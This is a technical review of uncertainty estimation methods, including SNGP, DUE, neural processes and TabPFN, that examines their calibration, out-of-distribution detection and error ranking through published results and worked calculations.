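The 2020 paper calls a model distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as the predictive variance, rises with the average squared distance between the input and the training inputs. Taken literally, this definition can require a model to be most certain where it has no data. If half the training inputs lie at $-3$ and half at $3$, the average squared distance is 9 at the empty midpoint and 18 at either cluster, so a distance-aware model would be most certain at the midpoint. A GP with a short lengthscale is a better guide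 to the intended behavior. Its variance is large at the midpoint because it depends mostly on the nearest training inputs.

To carry this behaviour over to a deep kernel, the network $h$ has to preserve distances at least roughly. The condition is a two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, bound:

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \le \lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert \le L_2\, d(x,x'), \qquad 0<L_1<L_2.$$

The lower bound prevents feature collapse by keeping the features of distant inputs far apart. The upper bound prevents small, meaningless changes to an input from moving its features a long way, which would make the model uncertain about inputs similar to its training data.

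Residual networks can provide both with little extra computation. Each block adds a correction to its input, $h_l(x)=x+g_l(x)$. If no correction can stretch a distance by more than a factor $\alpha<1$, it can't cancel the input it is added to, and a network of $m$ blocks satisfies the bound with $L_1=(1-\alpha)^m$ and $L_2=(1+\alpha)^m$. But the guarantee is weak. With four blocks and $\alpha=0.95$, $L_1$ is about 0.000006 and $L_2$ about 14, so the theorem would allow two inputs one unit apart to end up only about 0.000006 apart. Trained networks may preserve distances much better than this, but only experiments can show whether they do.

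### SNGP

Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes the hidden layers and the output layer of an ordinary residual classifier.

1. After each minibatch update, SNGP estimates the largest singular value of every hidden weight matrix, which is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If this exceeds a chosen limit $c$, SNGP scales the matrix down to the limit. This step is spectral normalization.
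2. The output layer turns the features $h$ into $D=1024$ random features, $\Phi=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(-Wh+b)$. The entries of $W$ and $b$ are random and stay fixed. The inner product of two such vectors approximates the squared exponential kernel, so a linear model on $\Phi$ approximates a GP on $h$.
3. Training learns output weights $\beta_k$ for each class $k$ together with the rest of the network. The score for the class, its logit, is $\Phi^\top\beta_k$.
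4. In the last pass through the training data, SNGP computes a covariance matrix for these weights, $\hat\Sigma_k=\left(I+\sum_i \hat p_{ik}(1-\hat p_{ik})\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top\right)^{-1}$, where $\hat p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for training example $i$.
5. For a new input, the logit has variance $\Phi^\top\hat\Sigma_k\Phi$. SNGP draws ten sets of logits and averages the resulting class probabilities, so a larger variance brings the probabilities closer together.

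A prediction takes a single pass through the network, because only the output layer needs repeated draws, and that layer takes little compute. The factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ makes this variance depend on the predicted probabilities, whereas the variance of a regression GP depends only on where the inputs lie. A training example predicted at 50% counts about 25 times as much as one predicted at 99%.

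The main tests used an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Out-of-distribution detection measures how well the network's uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 test images from other images, here either house numbers from the SVHN dataset or the different everyday objects in CIFAR-100. The detection scores in the table are areas under the precision-recall curve, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error, corrupted images | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 |
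|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalization only | 96.0% | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| GP layer only | 95.9% | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 |

Either change alone gives most of the gain in detecting house numbers (SVHN). Each alone makes calibration slightly worse, but together they reduce calibration error on corrupted images to about the level of an ensemble that takes six times as long per prediction. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the GP layer alone didn't improve SVHN detection, scoring 0.876 against 0.882 for the plain network, while SNGP reached 0.923. So the constraint on the hidden layers seems to matter, though how much depends on the dataset.

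In a language task that comes closer to a real decision to abstain, a chatbot handles 150 kinds of request and should recognize when a request is none of them. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen request outside the 150 kinds gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen one within them, so 0.5 is chance. SNGP raised the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.969 and lowered the calibration error from 0.024 to 0.014, almost matching the ensemble's 0.013.

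### DUE

van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that SNGP's random features have a flaw. They turn the GP into a linear model with a fixed number of weights, and enough data will pin down all the weights. The variance then shrinks everywhere, including where there is no data. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the inputs, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap after 1,000 training points, but after a million its intervals there were as narrow as those on the data.

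Their own method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), keeps a deep kernel but approximates the GP with inducing points, so its variance doesn't vanish in this way.

1. DUE runs 1,000 random training images through the untrained network and groups their features into clusters. The cluster centres become the starting inducing points, and the average distance between the features becomes the starting lengthscale.
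2. For each minibatch, it applies spectral normalization, including to the batch normalization layers, which rescale the features. SNGP leaves these layers alone, yet in ordinary trained networks they can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12.
3. The GP acts directly on the network's last 640 features. An earlier deep kernel method squeezed them into 25 dimensions, which makes collapse more likely.
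4. Gradient descent adjusts the network, the kernel settings and the inducing points together, to raise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

Ten inducing points were enough for DUE on CIFAR-10, and one pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary network. DUE was 95.6% accurate, and its calibration error of 0.018 was the same as SNGP's. Its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.958, compared with 0.940 for SNGP, 0.932 for an ordinary network and 0.967 for an ensemble of five.

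To show that the constraint matters, van Amersfoort and colleagues also trained two deep kernel methods without it. The AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.498, which is no better than chance, for one method and from 0.958 to 0.876 for the other. But the unconstrained versions also used a different network, an older design that has no residual blocks and is about two percentage points less accurate, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the constraint.

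It is also unclear whether the constrained network satisfies the two-sided bound. The theorem about residual blocks requires a limit below 1, but the lowest limit that kept good accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 3. A continuous map from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features must also give some different images identical features. van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the steps that shrink the image break the bound and that DUE's uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct. Liu and colleagues (2022) call strict preservation of distance impossible and probably undesirable, since a tight limit pushes each block towards returning its input unchanged and so restricts what the network can learn.

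DUE also did well in a direct test of deferral, in which models predicted how much an infant health programme would help each participant and referred the most uncertain cases to an expert. Referring the most uncertain 10% instead of a random 10% lowered DUE's root mean square error on the rest from 0.91 to 0.48, a reduction of 47%, compared with 33% for an ensemble of five networks. In a version with shifted inputs, where the expert took half the cases, DUE again had the lowest error, 1.05. Its lead there came more from better predictions than from better identification of the bad ones, since it was also the most accurate under random referral, and referring by uncertainty lowered its error by 36%, compared with about 45% for a network with Monte Carlo dropout.

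### Does detecting foreign inputs help to find errors?

House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and a model trained on CIFAR-10 misclassifies all of them. In use, a model is more often given familiar objects under worse conditions, and it classifies some of them correctly. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested SNGP and several other single-pass methods on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five increasing strengths.

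They use "calibration" to mean error ranking, measured by the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. Ordinary calibration isn't defined for most of the methods, because they produce a score instead of a probability. In a second experiment, models labelled every pixel of street scenes from a driving simulator. The models were trained on midday scenes and tested as the sun went down and rain increased. All figures in the table are AUROCs.

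| Method | Finding errors, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Finding errors, simulated driving | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.782 | 0.854 | not reported | not reported |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.843 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.744 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | 0.794 | not tested | 0.992 | 0.921 |
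| DDU | 0.673 | 0.467 | 0.663 | 0.638 |

The last three methods measure how unusual an input's features are compared with those of the training data. They differ in how they keep the features informative. DDU uses spectral normalization, MIR requires that a second network be able to reconstruct the image from the features, and DCU trains the network to tell individual images apart.

DCU shows most clearly that a method can be good at detecting foreign images without being good at finding errors. It was by far the best at the first but barely beat the plain network at the second. SNGP also detected CIFAR-100 images better than the ensemble and dropout did, but it was worse than both at finding errors on corrupted images. On the driving scenes, DDU was worse than chance at finding errors, so abstaining on random pixels would have worked better than abstaining on the ones it was most uncertain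 about.

SNGP was the best single-pass method overall. Postels and colleagues say it was the only one that consistently beat the plain network's own uncertainty, although it scored slightly lower on the driving scenes (0.853 against 0.854). They attribute its advantage to deriving uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities, whereas MIR, DCU and DDU compute their scores from the features alone.

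These results are compatible with the good calibration that Liu and colleagues reported for SNGP on corrupted images, because SNGP can lower its confidence by about the right amount across a set of blurred images without identifying which ones it gets wrong. Postels and colleagues overlook that earlier result when they write that previous tests used only familiar data. They left out DUE because they expected it to add little to SNGP, so their study gives no direct evidence on how well DUE's uncertainty ranks its errors.

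### Input distance and error

Spectral normalization controls Euclidean distance, which for images combines the differences across all pixel values. Brightening every value in a 32-by-32 colour image by 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a distance of 8.3 without changing the digit it shows. Changing every value in a five-by-five-pixel patch by 0.8 moves it only 6.9, but might turn a 3 into an 8. A network that preserved these distances would place the brightened image farther from the original than the one with the altered patch.

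Liu and colleagues are aware of this. They measure distance by meaning, so two sentences are close if they say the same thing in different words. They argue that the two-sided bound usually leads a network to preserve this distance. Postels and colleagues doubt that it does for images. They varied the strength of the regularization in several methods and tested them on rotated handwritten digits. Stronger regularization was clearly associated with better error ranking only for MIR, which doesn't use a distance between inputs at all.

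An input's distance from the training data doesn't determine the model's error, even if that distance captures differences in meaning perfectly. A model trained on flats may price a farmhouse correctly because the same rule happens to hold for farmhouses, and it may misprice a flat that resembles hundreds of training flats because such flats sell for very different amounts. Uncertainty based only on distance is too high for the farmhouse and too low for the flat. The standard model can't correct for this because it uses the same noise variance for every input.

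### Making the embeddings probabilistic

Postels and colleagues suspect that single-pass methods also suffer from treating the network's weights as known. In 2021, Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues, in *Deep Kernels with Probabilistic Embeddings for Small-Data Learning*, proposed a deep kernel that doesn't. They keep ten versions of the network's weights, so that each input has ten positions in feature space (its probabilistic embedding) instead of one. The kernel between two inputs is the average over all pairs of positions,

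$$K(x,x')=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{l=1}^{10}\sum_{l'=1}^{10}k\big(g_l(x),g_{l'}(x')\big),$$

and training adjusts the ten versions together to maximize the marginal likelihood.

The tests used six regression datasets with only 50 to 500 labels. Mallick and colleagues report lower error than ordinary deep kernel learning on all of them, and a better test log likelihood than both ordinary deep kernel learning and ordinary GPs. This is evidence that averaging over weights reduces overfitting when labels are scarce, as it did for Ober and colleagues. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so the tests don't show whether the model notices inputs far from its training data.

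The formula gives some reason for caution about such inputs, because strong disagreement among the ten networks lowers this model's uncertainty about its function values, whereas most methods would treat it as a warning. If the networks place an input at ten widely separated positions, only the ten pairs that match a position with itself contribute to the kernel of that input with itself, so the kernel is 0.1 instead of 1. The posterior variance can't exceed that value.

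Their variant for unlabelled data has a related problem. It adds the average posterior variance on unlabelled inputs to the training loss, so training moves the features of these inputs towards those of labelled ones. This may help accuracy, but it works against distance awareness by rewarding certainty on inputs without labels to check the predictions against.

### Work since 2025

Recent papers mostly adopt the two-sided bound instead of retesting it. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* uses it in deep kernels that predict several outputs. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) applies it to part of a neural process and reports better calibration and better separation of inputs unlike the training data. *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science* (2025) combines a constrained network with random features, much as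 SNGP does, and still rescales the variance afterwards to make it reliable on familiar data. The constraint is meant to make the variance grow away from the training data, but the scale of the variance has to be adjusted separately.

Earlier work had suggested that training a deep kernel on many different tasks might prevent feature collapse, but *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* found that this wasn't guaranteed. Its model avoided collapse with the help of other design choices, including a narrow prior that kept the kernel's lengthscales from changing much within a task. When the lengthscales could become short, the network seemed to move inputs closer together in response. This explanation is preliminary and comes from one application. The 2021 comparison by Postels and colleagues still appears to be the most direct evidence on whether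 SNGP's uncertainty identifies its errors, and it covers only image tasks.

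## Are neural processes calibrated on new tasks?

A deep kernel model usually learns which inputs are similar from a single dataset, so its training never tests whether its confidence is right on another dataset. A neural process trains on many small datasets, or tasks, and its loss penalizes misplaced confidence on each of them. This suits sensor data, where thousands of stations might each supply a short series of readings and the model has to predict a new station's readings from its first few. If the new station resembles the training stations, theory gives good reason to expect calibrated predictions, but the evidence that trained networks come close to this is weaker.

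### How a conditional neural process works

Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, introduced the conditional neural process (CNP), which makes a prediction in three steps.

1. An encoder network $h$ turns each labelled example in the context set into a vector of numbers, its code: $r_i=h(x_i,y_i)$. In their regression experiments each code had 128 numbers.
2. The model averages the codes, $r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$. The average has the same length for any number of examples, and their order makes no difference.
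3. A decoder network $g$ takes the average code and a target input $x_*$, and returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution for the label.

A trained neural process needs no further training for a new task. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of context and target points, whereas the computation for an exact Gaussian process (GP) grows with the cube of that number.

Each training step draws a function, picks a random number of its points as context, and adjusts both networks to raise the log density of the function's labels given that context.

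### What log-loss training aims for

Write $C$ for the context set and $q(y\mid x,C)$ for the network's predictive distribution. Many different functions $f$ could have produced the same context. If we treat the distribution of training functions as a prior, the posterior predictive distribution of a new label is

$$p(y\mid x,C)=\int p(y\mid x,f)\,p(f\mid C)\,df.$$

For a fixed context and target input, the expected log loss splits into two parts:

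$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[-\log q(y\mid x,C)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[-\log p(y\mid x,C)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(p\,\Vert\,q\right).$$

The network does not affect the first part. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The loss averaged over all contexts and targets is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution for every one of them. Training needs only samples of tasks and does not require computing $p(f\mid C)$. The same argument justifies prior-fitted networks.

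The derivation assumes that the target label isn't already in the context, but Garnelo and colleagues also score the model on the context points. This is harmless for noise-free functions, but with noisy labels it rewards the model for repeating the recorded label with zero variance.

A CNP can output only normal distributions, so at best it matches the mean and variance of the posterior predictive distribution. That is enough for tasks drawn from one GP, where the true distribution is normal. But suppose that, given the context, the label is equally likely to be 1 or $-1$. The best normal distribution has mean 0 and variance 1. Its 50% interval, $\pm 0.67$, contains neither label, and its 90% interval, $\pm 1.64$, contains both.

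### Calibration on average and for one task

If the network matches the posterior predictive distribution, the label falls below the predicted $p$-quantile with probability $p$ for every context, so the model is calibrated on average over the training tasks. As with a GP whose prior is correct, this doesn't guarantee that the intervals are right for any particular task.

Suppose each task is to estimate a sensor's constant offset $\theta$, and that offsets across the training sensors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The context is a single reading of the offset, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Given a reading $y$, the ideal model predicts an offset of $0.8y$ with a standard deviation of 0.447, so its 90% interval is $0.8y$ plus or minus 0.74. Over all sensors, 90% of these intervals contain the true offset. This coverage is 93% for a sensor whose offset is 0 but only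 63% for one whose offset is 3, which is rare in training, because the model pulls every estimate towards 0.

For a sensor of another kind, with an offset of 6, the model gives intervals that are exactly as wide as the others but contain the truth 12% of the time. Better training on the original sensors wouldn't help, since the model is already perfect for them.

Real networks also fall short of the ideal on tasks like those in training. They learn from a finite number of tasks and may overfit to them. They also may not be flexible enough to represent the right answer. Even the ordinary GP that Iwata and Kumagai fitted across tasks was miscalibrated on new shop-sales tasks.

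### What later architectures changed

*Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) describes the CNP as choosing among GPs that don't model dependencies between target outputs. Its uncertainty can therefore be wrong for any quantity that combines several predictions. If ten neighbouring weather stations have perfectly correlated errors with standard deviation 1, the error of their average also has standard deviation 1. A CNP with the correct variance for each station would give 0.32, because it treats the errors as independent.

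Latent neural processes address this by adding a random code. As *Bootstrapping Neural Processes* (2020) explains, the encoder outputs a normal distribution over a variable $z$ instead of a fixed code. Each draw of $z$ gives a whole function, so errors at different targets can be correlated. However, these models are harder to train. *GP-ConvCNP* (2021) notes that they maximize a lower bound on the likelihood instead of the likelihood itself. The log-loss argument therefore no longer applies exactly.

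Both versions tend to underfit, so their predictions miss even the labelled context points. In *Attentive Neural Processes* (2019), Kim and colleagues suspected the averaging step, because it gives every context point the same weight whatever the target. A GP avoids this because its kernel gives nearby points more influence. To fix the problem, they used attention, which computes a separate weighted average for each target and learns which context points should count most. This improved the fit at the context points but required more computation.

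Gordon and colleagues (2020) used convolutions to make a CNP translation equivariant, so that shifting all the inputs shifts the predictions by the same amount. An ordinary CNP trained on inputs between $-2$ and 2 is not guaranteed to predict sensibly at 10, but a convolutional one treats a familiar pattern at 10 as it would at 0. This helps only if the process behaves the same way everywhere.

Transformer neural processes (Nguyen and Grover, 2022) use attention throughout and can predict targets one at a time, conditioning each prediction on the previous ones. Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) applied the same procedure to existing CNPs without retraining them. The model draws a label for one target and adds it to the context before predicting the next. This restores dependencies between targets, but it takes one pass per target, and the result can depend on the order.

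### Comparisons with the exact Gaussian process

When training tasks are drawn from a known GP, a model's predictions can be compared with the exact posterior. Garnelo and colleagues drew one-dimensional functions from a GP and compared the CNP with a GP that had the correct settings, which no model can beat on average. In plots of predictions from 5 and 50 context points, the CNP's mean and variance were close to the GP's but less smooth, and its variance fell as the context grew. They concluded that the CNP estimated its uncertainty very accurately, but plots of a few functions can't establish interval coverage. The CNP also underfit, a problem that attention was meant to fix. On images of handwritten digits, it couldn't reproduce the picture exactly even when the context contained every pixel.

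*Evidential Conditional Neural Processes* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) reports results on 2,000 test tasks drawn from a GP with variance 1 and lengthscale 0.6, with five context points each. The longer 2022 version of the paper defines one of the measures, Inclusion@1, as the share of true values that lie within one predicted variance of the prediction. An ordinary interval would use the standard deviation instead. Because Inclusion@1 uses the variance, its correct value depends on how uncertain the model should be. The fourth column gives the range of values consistent with the mean squared error for a calibrated model with normal predictions and variances between 0 and 1.

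| Model | Mean squared error | Inclusion@1 | Range if calibrated | Targets more uncertain than the nearest context point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent neural process | 0.348 | 0.205 | 0.24–0.44 | 69% |
| CNP | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.22–0.43 | 78% |
| Attentive neural process | 0.322 | 0.318 | 0.22–0.43 | 88% |

The latent neural process falls just below its range, which suggests overconfidence, but the margin is less than two standard deviations across the five training runs. The results for the other two are consistent with good calibration but don't demonstrate it, because the ranges are wide.

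The last column is easier to interpret. With noise-free labels, an exact GP has almost no variance at the context points, so it should be more uncertain at nearly 100% of targets than at the nearest context point. The CNP was no more uncertain at about a fifth of targets than at the nearest context point. So underfitting affects the variance as well as the mean, and attention reduces it in both.

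### Does the variance fall for the right reason?

*Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (Naderiparizi, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) examines how latent neural processes become more certain as the context grows. The models fill in missing pixels of an image. The paper measures uncertainty as the entropy of the distribution over the latent variable $z$. This entropy kept falling as more pixels were added to the context, even for contexts larger than any in training.

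The architecture doesn't guarantee that uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. Averaging the codes of the context points discards how many there were. If every reading in a context occurs twice, the average code and the predicted variance stay the same, whereas a GP with noisy labels would become more certain. The network has to infer the amount of evidence indirectly, and Naderiparizi and colleagues found that a classifier could recover the context size from the pooled code. They attribute this to larger random contexts being more likely to include informative pixels. When they chose the most informative pixels, the entropy fell much faster. They also replaced the average with the maximum of each number across the codes. The network can then more easily learn to reduce its uncertainty as evidence accumulates, and this version performed better.

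They call the resulting uncertainty calibrated, meaning that the model generates varied images from small contexts and realistic images from contexts of any size. A model can do this without its intervals having the stated coverage, because its variance could fall too fast or too slowly as it gets more data.

Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, studies a related flaw. A GP's predictions before and after a new observation come from one joint distribution. A CNP's do not, because its joint prediction treats the targets as independent, and under that distribution learning one label should change nothing about the others. Young measures the violation by the divergence between the prediction at a target with the new point in the context and the prediction without it. For a decoder that is linear in the average code and has constant variance $\sigma^2$,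 the gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{\lVert W(x_\dagger)^\top\left(h(x_*,y_*)-r\right)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2(n+1)^2},$$

where $x_\dagger$ is the target, $(x_*,y_*)$ the new point, $r$ the average code of the $n$ old points, and $W$ the decoder's weights. The reason for the square is that one extra point moves an average of $n$ codes by an amount proportional to $1/(n+1)$. If the weights, codes and noise all have size 1, the gap is at most 0.056 nats with five context points and 0.0002 with a hundred. Young concludes that the inconsistency can matter with fewer than ten context points and is negligible with more than fifty.

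The conclusion is too reassuring if we care about uncertainty. As Young points out, a gap of zero would mean that the model ignores new evidence, so the gap measures how far the model updates. Sometimes it should update a lot. Suppose a hundred context points are all far from a target, and the next one is exactly at the target. In a GP with signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, the variance at the target drops from about 1 to 0.01, a change of at least 1.8 nats. A CNP that averages its codes can match this only if its decoder's output changes very sharply in response to a tiny change in the average. A small gap with a large context may therefore be a sign of underfitting.

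### Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

A CNP's variance doesn't separate noise from lack of knowledge. A latent neural process can separate them by drawing many values of $z$. The variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part, and the average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric part. Pandey and Yu wanted the same separation without repeated draws. Their evidential conditional neural process (ECNP) keeps the encoder and the averaging but has a decoder with four outputs, $\gamma$, $v$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These describe a distribution over the label's unknown mean and variance. The prediction is $\gamma$, and

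$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{v(\alpha-1)}.$$

The quantity $v$ acts as a count of imaginary observations behind the predicted mean. With $\alpha=3$, $\beta=2$ and $v=4$, the aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.25.

The training loss has three terms. The first is the usual negative log likelihood. The second multiplies the size of the error by a measure of the model's total confidence, so it penalizes confident mistakes. The third multiplies $v$ by the distance from the target to the nearest context point, which raises the epistemic variance far from the data.

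The log likelihood can't determine the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty because it depends on $v$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+v)/v$. For example, changing $v$ from 4 to 1 and $\beta$ from 2 to 1.25 leaves the predictive distribution unchanged but makes the aleatoric and epistemic variances both 0.625. No amount of data can resolve this, so the split depends on the other two terms, whose weights the user chooses. Adding these terms also moves the optimum away from the posterior predictive distribution. In experiments in the longer version of the paper, too much weight on the second term made the uncertainty large even where the predictions were accurate.

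On the GP tasks, the ECNP raised Inclusion@1 from the CNP's 0.362 to 0.435, and adding attention raised it to 0.505. Pandey and Yu count higher values as better. A calibrated model with normal predictions and the same errors couldn't exceed 0.42 or 0.43, so the increase may mean that the uncertainty has become too large. (The ECNP's predictions follow a Student t distribution, which allows somewhat higher values.)

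A test with noisy contexts gives better evidence for the separation. Pandey and Yu trained the ECNP on clean functions, then added increasing noise to the context labels of new tasks. Both the error and the average aleatoric uncertainty grew with the noise. This shows that aleatoric uncertainty can be used to identify a noisy task, but not that it can be used to identify the bad predictions within one.

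They also trained a CNP and an ECNP on sine waves with inputs from $-5$ to 5 and plotted the predictions between 5 and 10. Both models were wrong there, but the CNP remained confident, while the ECNP's epistemic uncertainty was high. The third loss term is designed to make this high uncertainty likely, so it reflects distance from the context rather than error.

### Tasks outside the training family

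Simulated tasks let researchers check coverage both inside and outside the training range. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) does this for a network closely related to neural processes, which takes a dataset and returns a distribution over the unknown parameters of a statistical model. The table shows the coverage of the network's 90% intervals.

| Simulated tasks | Coverage of 90% intervals |
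|---|---|
| Within the training ranges | 87.5% |
| 320 to 400 observations | 90.7% |
| 384 to 1,024 observations | 57% |
| 24 to 64 dimensions | 74% |

Within the training ranges, coverage of the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals was also within three percentage points of the targets. Training on many tasks can therefore produce nearly calibrated uncertainty on new tasks of the same kind.

The failure with more observations is more surprising, because extra data should make inference easier. One possible explanation is that the stated widths keep shrinking as the dataset grows, while the network's own approximation error does not. This also casts doubt on the latent neural processes whose entropy kept falling beyond the dataset sizes they were trained on. Naderiparizi and colleagues treat this as successful generalization, but entropy would also fall if the models were becoming overconfident.

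Theory gives a reason to expect classifiers to be overconfident far from the data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) describes a classifier much like a CNP. It takes a patient's earlier brain scans and disease scores as context and predicts the score that goes with a later scan. Like most modern networks, its decoder is piecewise linear. If one input, such as time, keeps increasing, the network eventually stays on a single linear piece, and the gap between the logits of the top two classes grows in proportion to time. A gap that widens by 0.5 a year reaches 8.5 after 17 years, which corresponds to a probability of 99.98% when there are two classes. Hoffmann and Klein prove that the probability of one class approaches 1 for almost any input. The context can change how soon this happens but can't prevent it, and the result extends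 to CNPs.

Their remedy is a Bayesian last layer, which averages each patient's predictions over plausible values of the final weights. They tested it on 1,000 simulated patients with ten possible scores, using context from a period of about 14 months and targets up to several years before or after it. Accuracy fell from 78% inside the period to 14% outside it, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The calibration error outside the period was 0.64 for the original model and 0.39 with the Bayesian layer. If the models were overconfident throughout, these figures imply average confidences of about 78% and 53%. The layer reduces the calibration error substantially, but the corrected probabilities are still too inaccurate to rely on.

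The effect was smaller on real patients. Hoffmann and Klein trained on scans from 2005 to 2008 and tested on later scans of participants in the original study. The Bayesian layer reduced the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.18 on 92 observations from 2016 to 2022, and from 0.28 to 0.18 on 11 observations from 2023 to 2025. Eleven observations are too few to measure calibration error precisely. In both periods, the negative log likelihood was the same to two decimal places with and without the layer. Hoffmann and Klein also set the prior variance of the final weights partly using a small fraction of data from outside the training period, so the improvement depended on having some data from the new conditions.

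## How good is the uncertainty of tabular models pretrained on synthetic data?

Unlike a neural process, which trains on tasks similar to those it will be used for, a prior-fitted network (PFN) such as TabPFN or TabICL trains on synthetic tables and is then used on real data such as hospital records and sales figures. In tests so far, its uncertainty has mostly been about the right size on average, sometimes even on data very unlike the synthetic tables. There is much less evidence on whether this uncertainty is larger for the rows that the network gets wrong.

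### Training on invented tables

Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) in 2021. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) describes how current PFNs are trained.

1. A generator draws a random structural causal model, which is a graph whose nodes each depend on other nodes through a random function. In TabICLv2 the graph has between 2 and 32 nodes.
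2. The generator passes random noise through the graph to produce the rows of a table. Some nodes become columns, one becomes the label, and the rest stay hidden.
3. A transformer learns to predict the labels of some rows from the other, labelled rows, and the process repeats with a new table.

The network with the lowest possible expected log loss outputs the posterior predictive distribution, by the same argument as for neural processes. If the generator ran forever and we kept only the synthetic tables whose labelled rows match the user's, the predictive distribution for a new row would be the distribution of its label across those tables. This is the right distribution for the user if their table could just as well have come from the generator.

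Unlike a conditional neural process, a PFN can predict distributions that aren't normal. TabICL, for example, outputs 999 quantiles, so its predictions can be skewed or have several peaks. But like a conditional neural process, it predicts each row separately, so its output doesn't give the uncertainty of an average over many rows.

### TabPFN against default Gaussian processes

Johnson and colleagues compared TabPFN v2.5 with default Gaussian processes (GPs) on six test functions and two real datasets, with 20 training sets per setting. The table shows median results, with the lower of two noise levels for the test functions. Errors are root mean square errors, in standard deviations of the label. The score is the interval score for 95% intervals, split into the average width and the penalty for misses. (The parts don't always add up exactly, because all the figures are medians.)

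| Problem | Training points | GP error | GP score (width + penalty) | TabPFN error | TabPFN score (width + penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckling, 4 inputs | 40 | 0.174 | 1.567 (0.044 + 1.523) | 0.419 | 0.656 (0.655 + 0.001) |
| Buckling, 4 inputs | 160 | 0.016 | 0.056 (0.025 + 0.031) | 0.097 | 0.155 (0.153 + 0.002) |
| Griewank, 10 inputs | 100 | 0.011 | 0.111 (0.111 + 0.000) | 0.512 | 2.460 (2.270 + 0.190) |
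| Griewank, 10 inputs | 400 | 0.007 | 0.033 (0.028 + 0.005) | 0.100 | 0.469 (0.444 + 0.024) |
| Dixon-Price, 40 inputs | 1,600 | 0.431 | 2.086 (1.481 + 0.605) | 0.231 | 1.141 (1.066 + 0.075) |
| Elevators (real), 18 inputs | 720 | 0.324 | 1.685 (1.245 + 0.413) | 0.288 | 1.327 (1.029 + 0.297) |
| Pumadyn (real), 32 inputs | 1,280 | 0.186 | 0.950 (0.865 + 0.085) | 0.250 | 1.137 (0.907 + 0.231) |

On Griewank with 100 points, TabPFN's score is 22 times worse than the GP's because its predictions are worse, not because its uncertainty is poorly calibrated. A calibrated model with normal errors and the same uncertainty everywhere would have a score of about 4.7 times its error, and TabPFN's score is 4.8 times its error. Its intervals are wide, as they should be given how large its errors are. The GP's intervals are about two and a half times wider than its errors warrant, but its errors are so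 small that this hardly matters.

Buckling with 40 points, the earlier example of the interval score, is the reverse. The GP predicts better, but its intervals miss so badly that its score is nine times its error. TabPFN's score is only 1.6 times its error, with almost no misses. Intervals of constant width could hardly achieve this, because an interval 0.655 wide centred on the prediction extends only about 0.33 to each side, less than the typical error of 0.419. TabPFN's intervals must have been wider for rows with large errors. This suggests good error ranking, although Johnson and colleagues didn't measure it, and the error and score are medians that may come from different runs.

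In the five table rows that aren't about Buckling, TabPFN's score is between 4.5 and 5 times its error. This is consistent with intervals that are about the right width on average but don't identify the bad predictions particularly well. For comparison, a calibrated model that could identify which half of the cases had errors three times as large would have a ratio of 4.2. The check is rough, since good ranking and poor calibration can offset each other, but it does show that the score mostly follows accuracy here. Johnson and colleagues note that on the real datasets the more accurate method also had the better score, and take this as a sign that both methods have decent uncertainty estimates. This is weak evidence, because the same would happen if both methods' estimates were mediocre.

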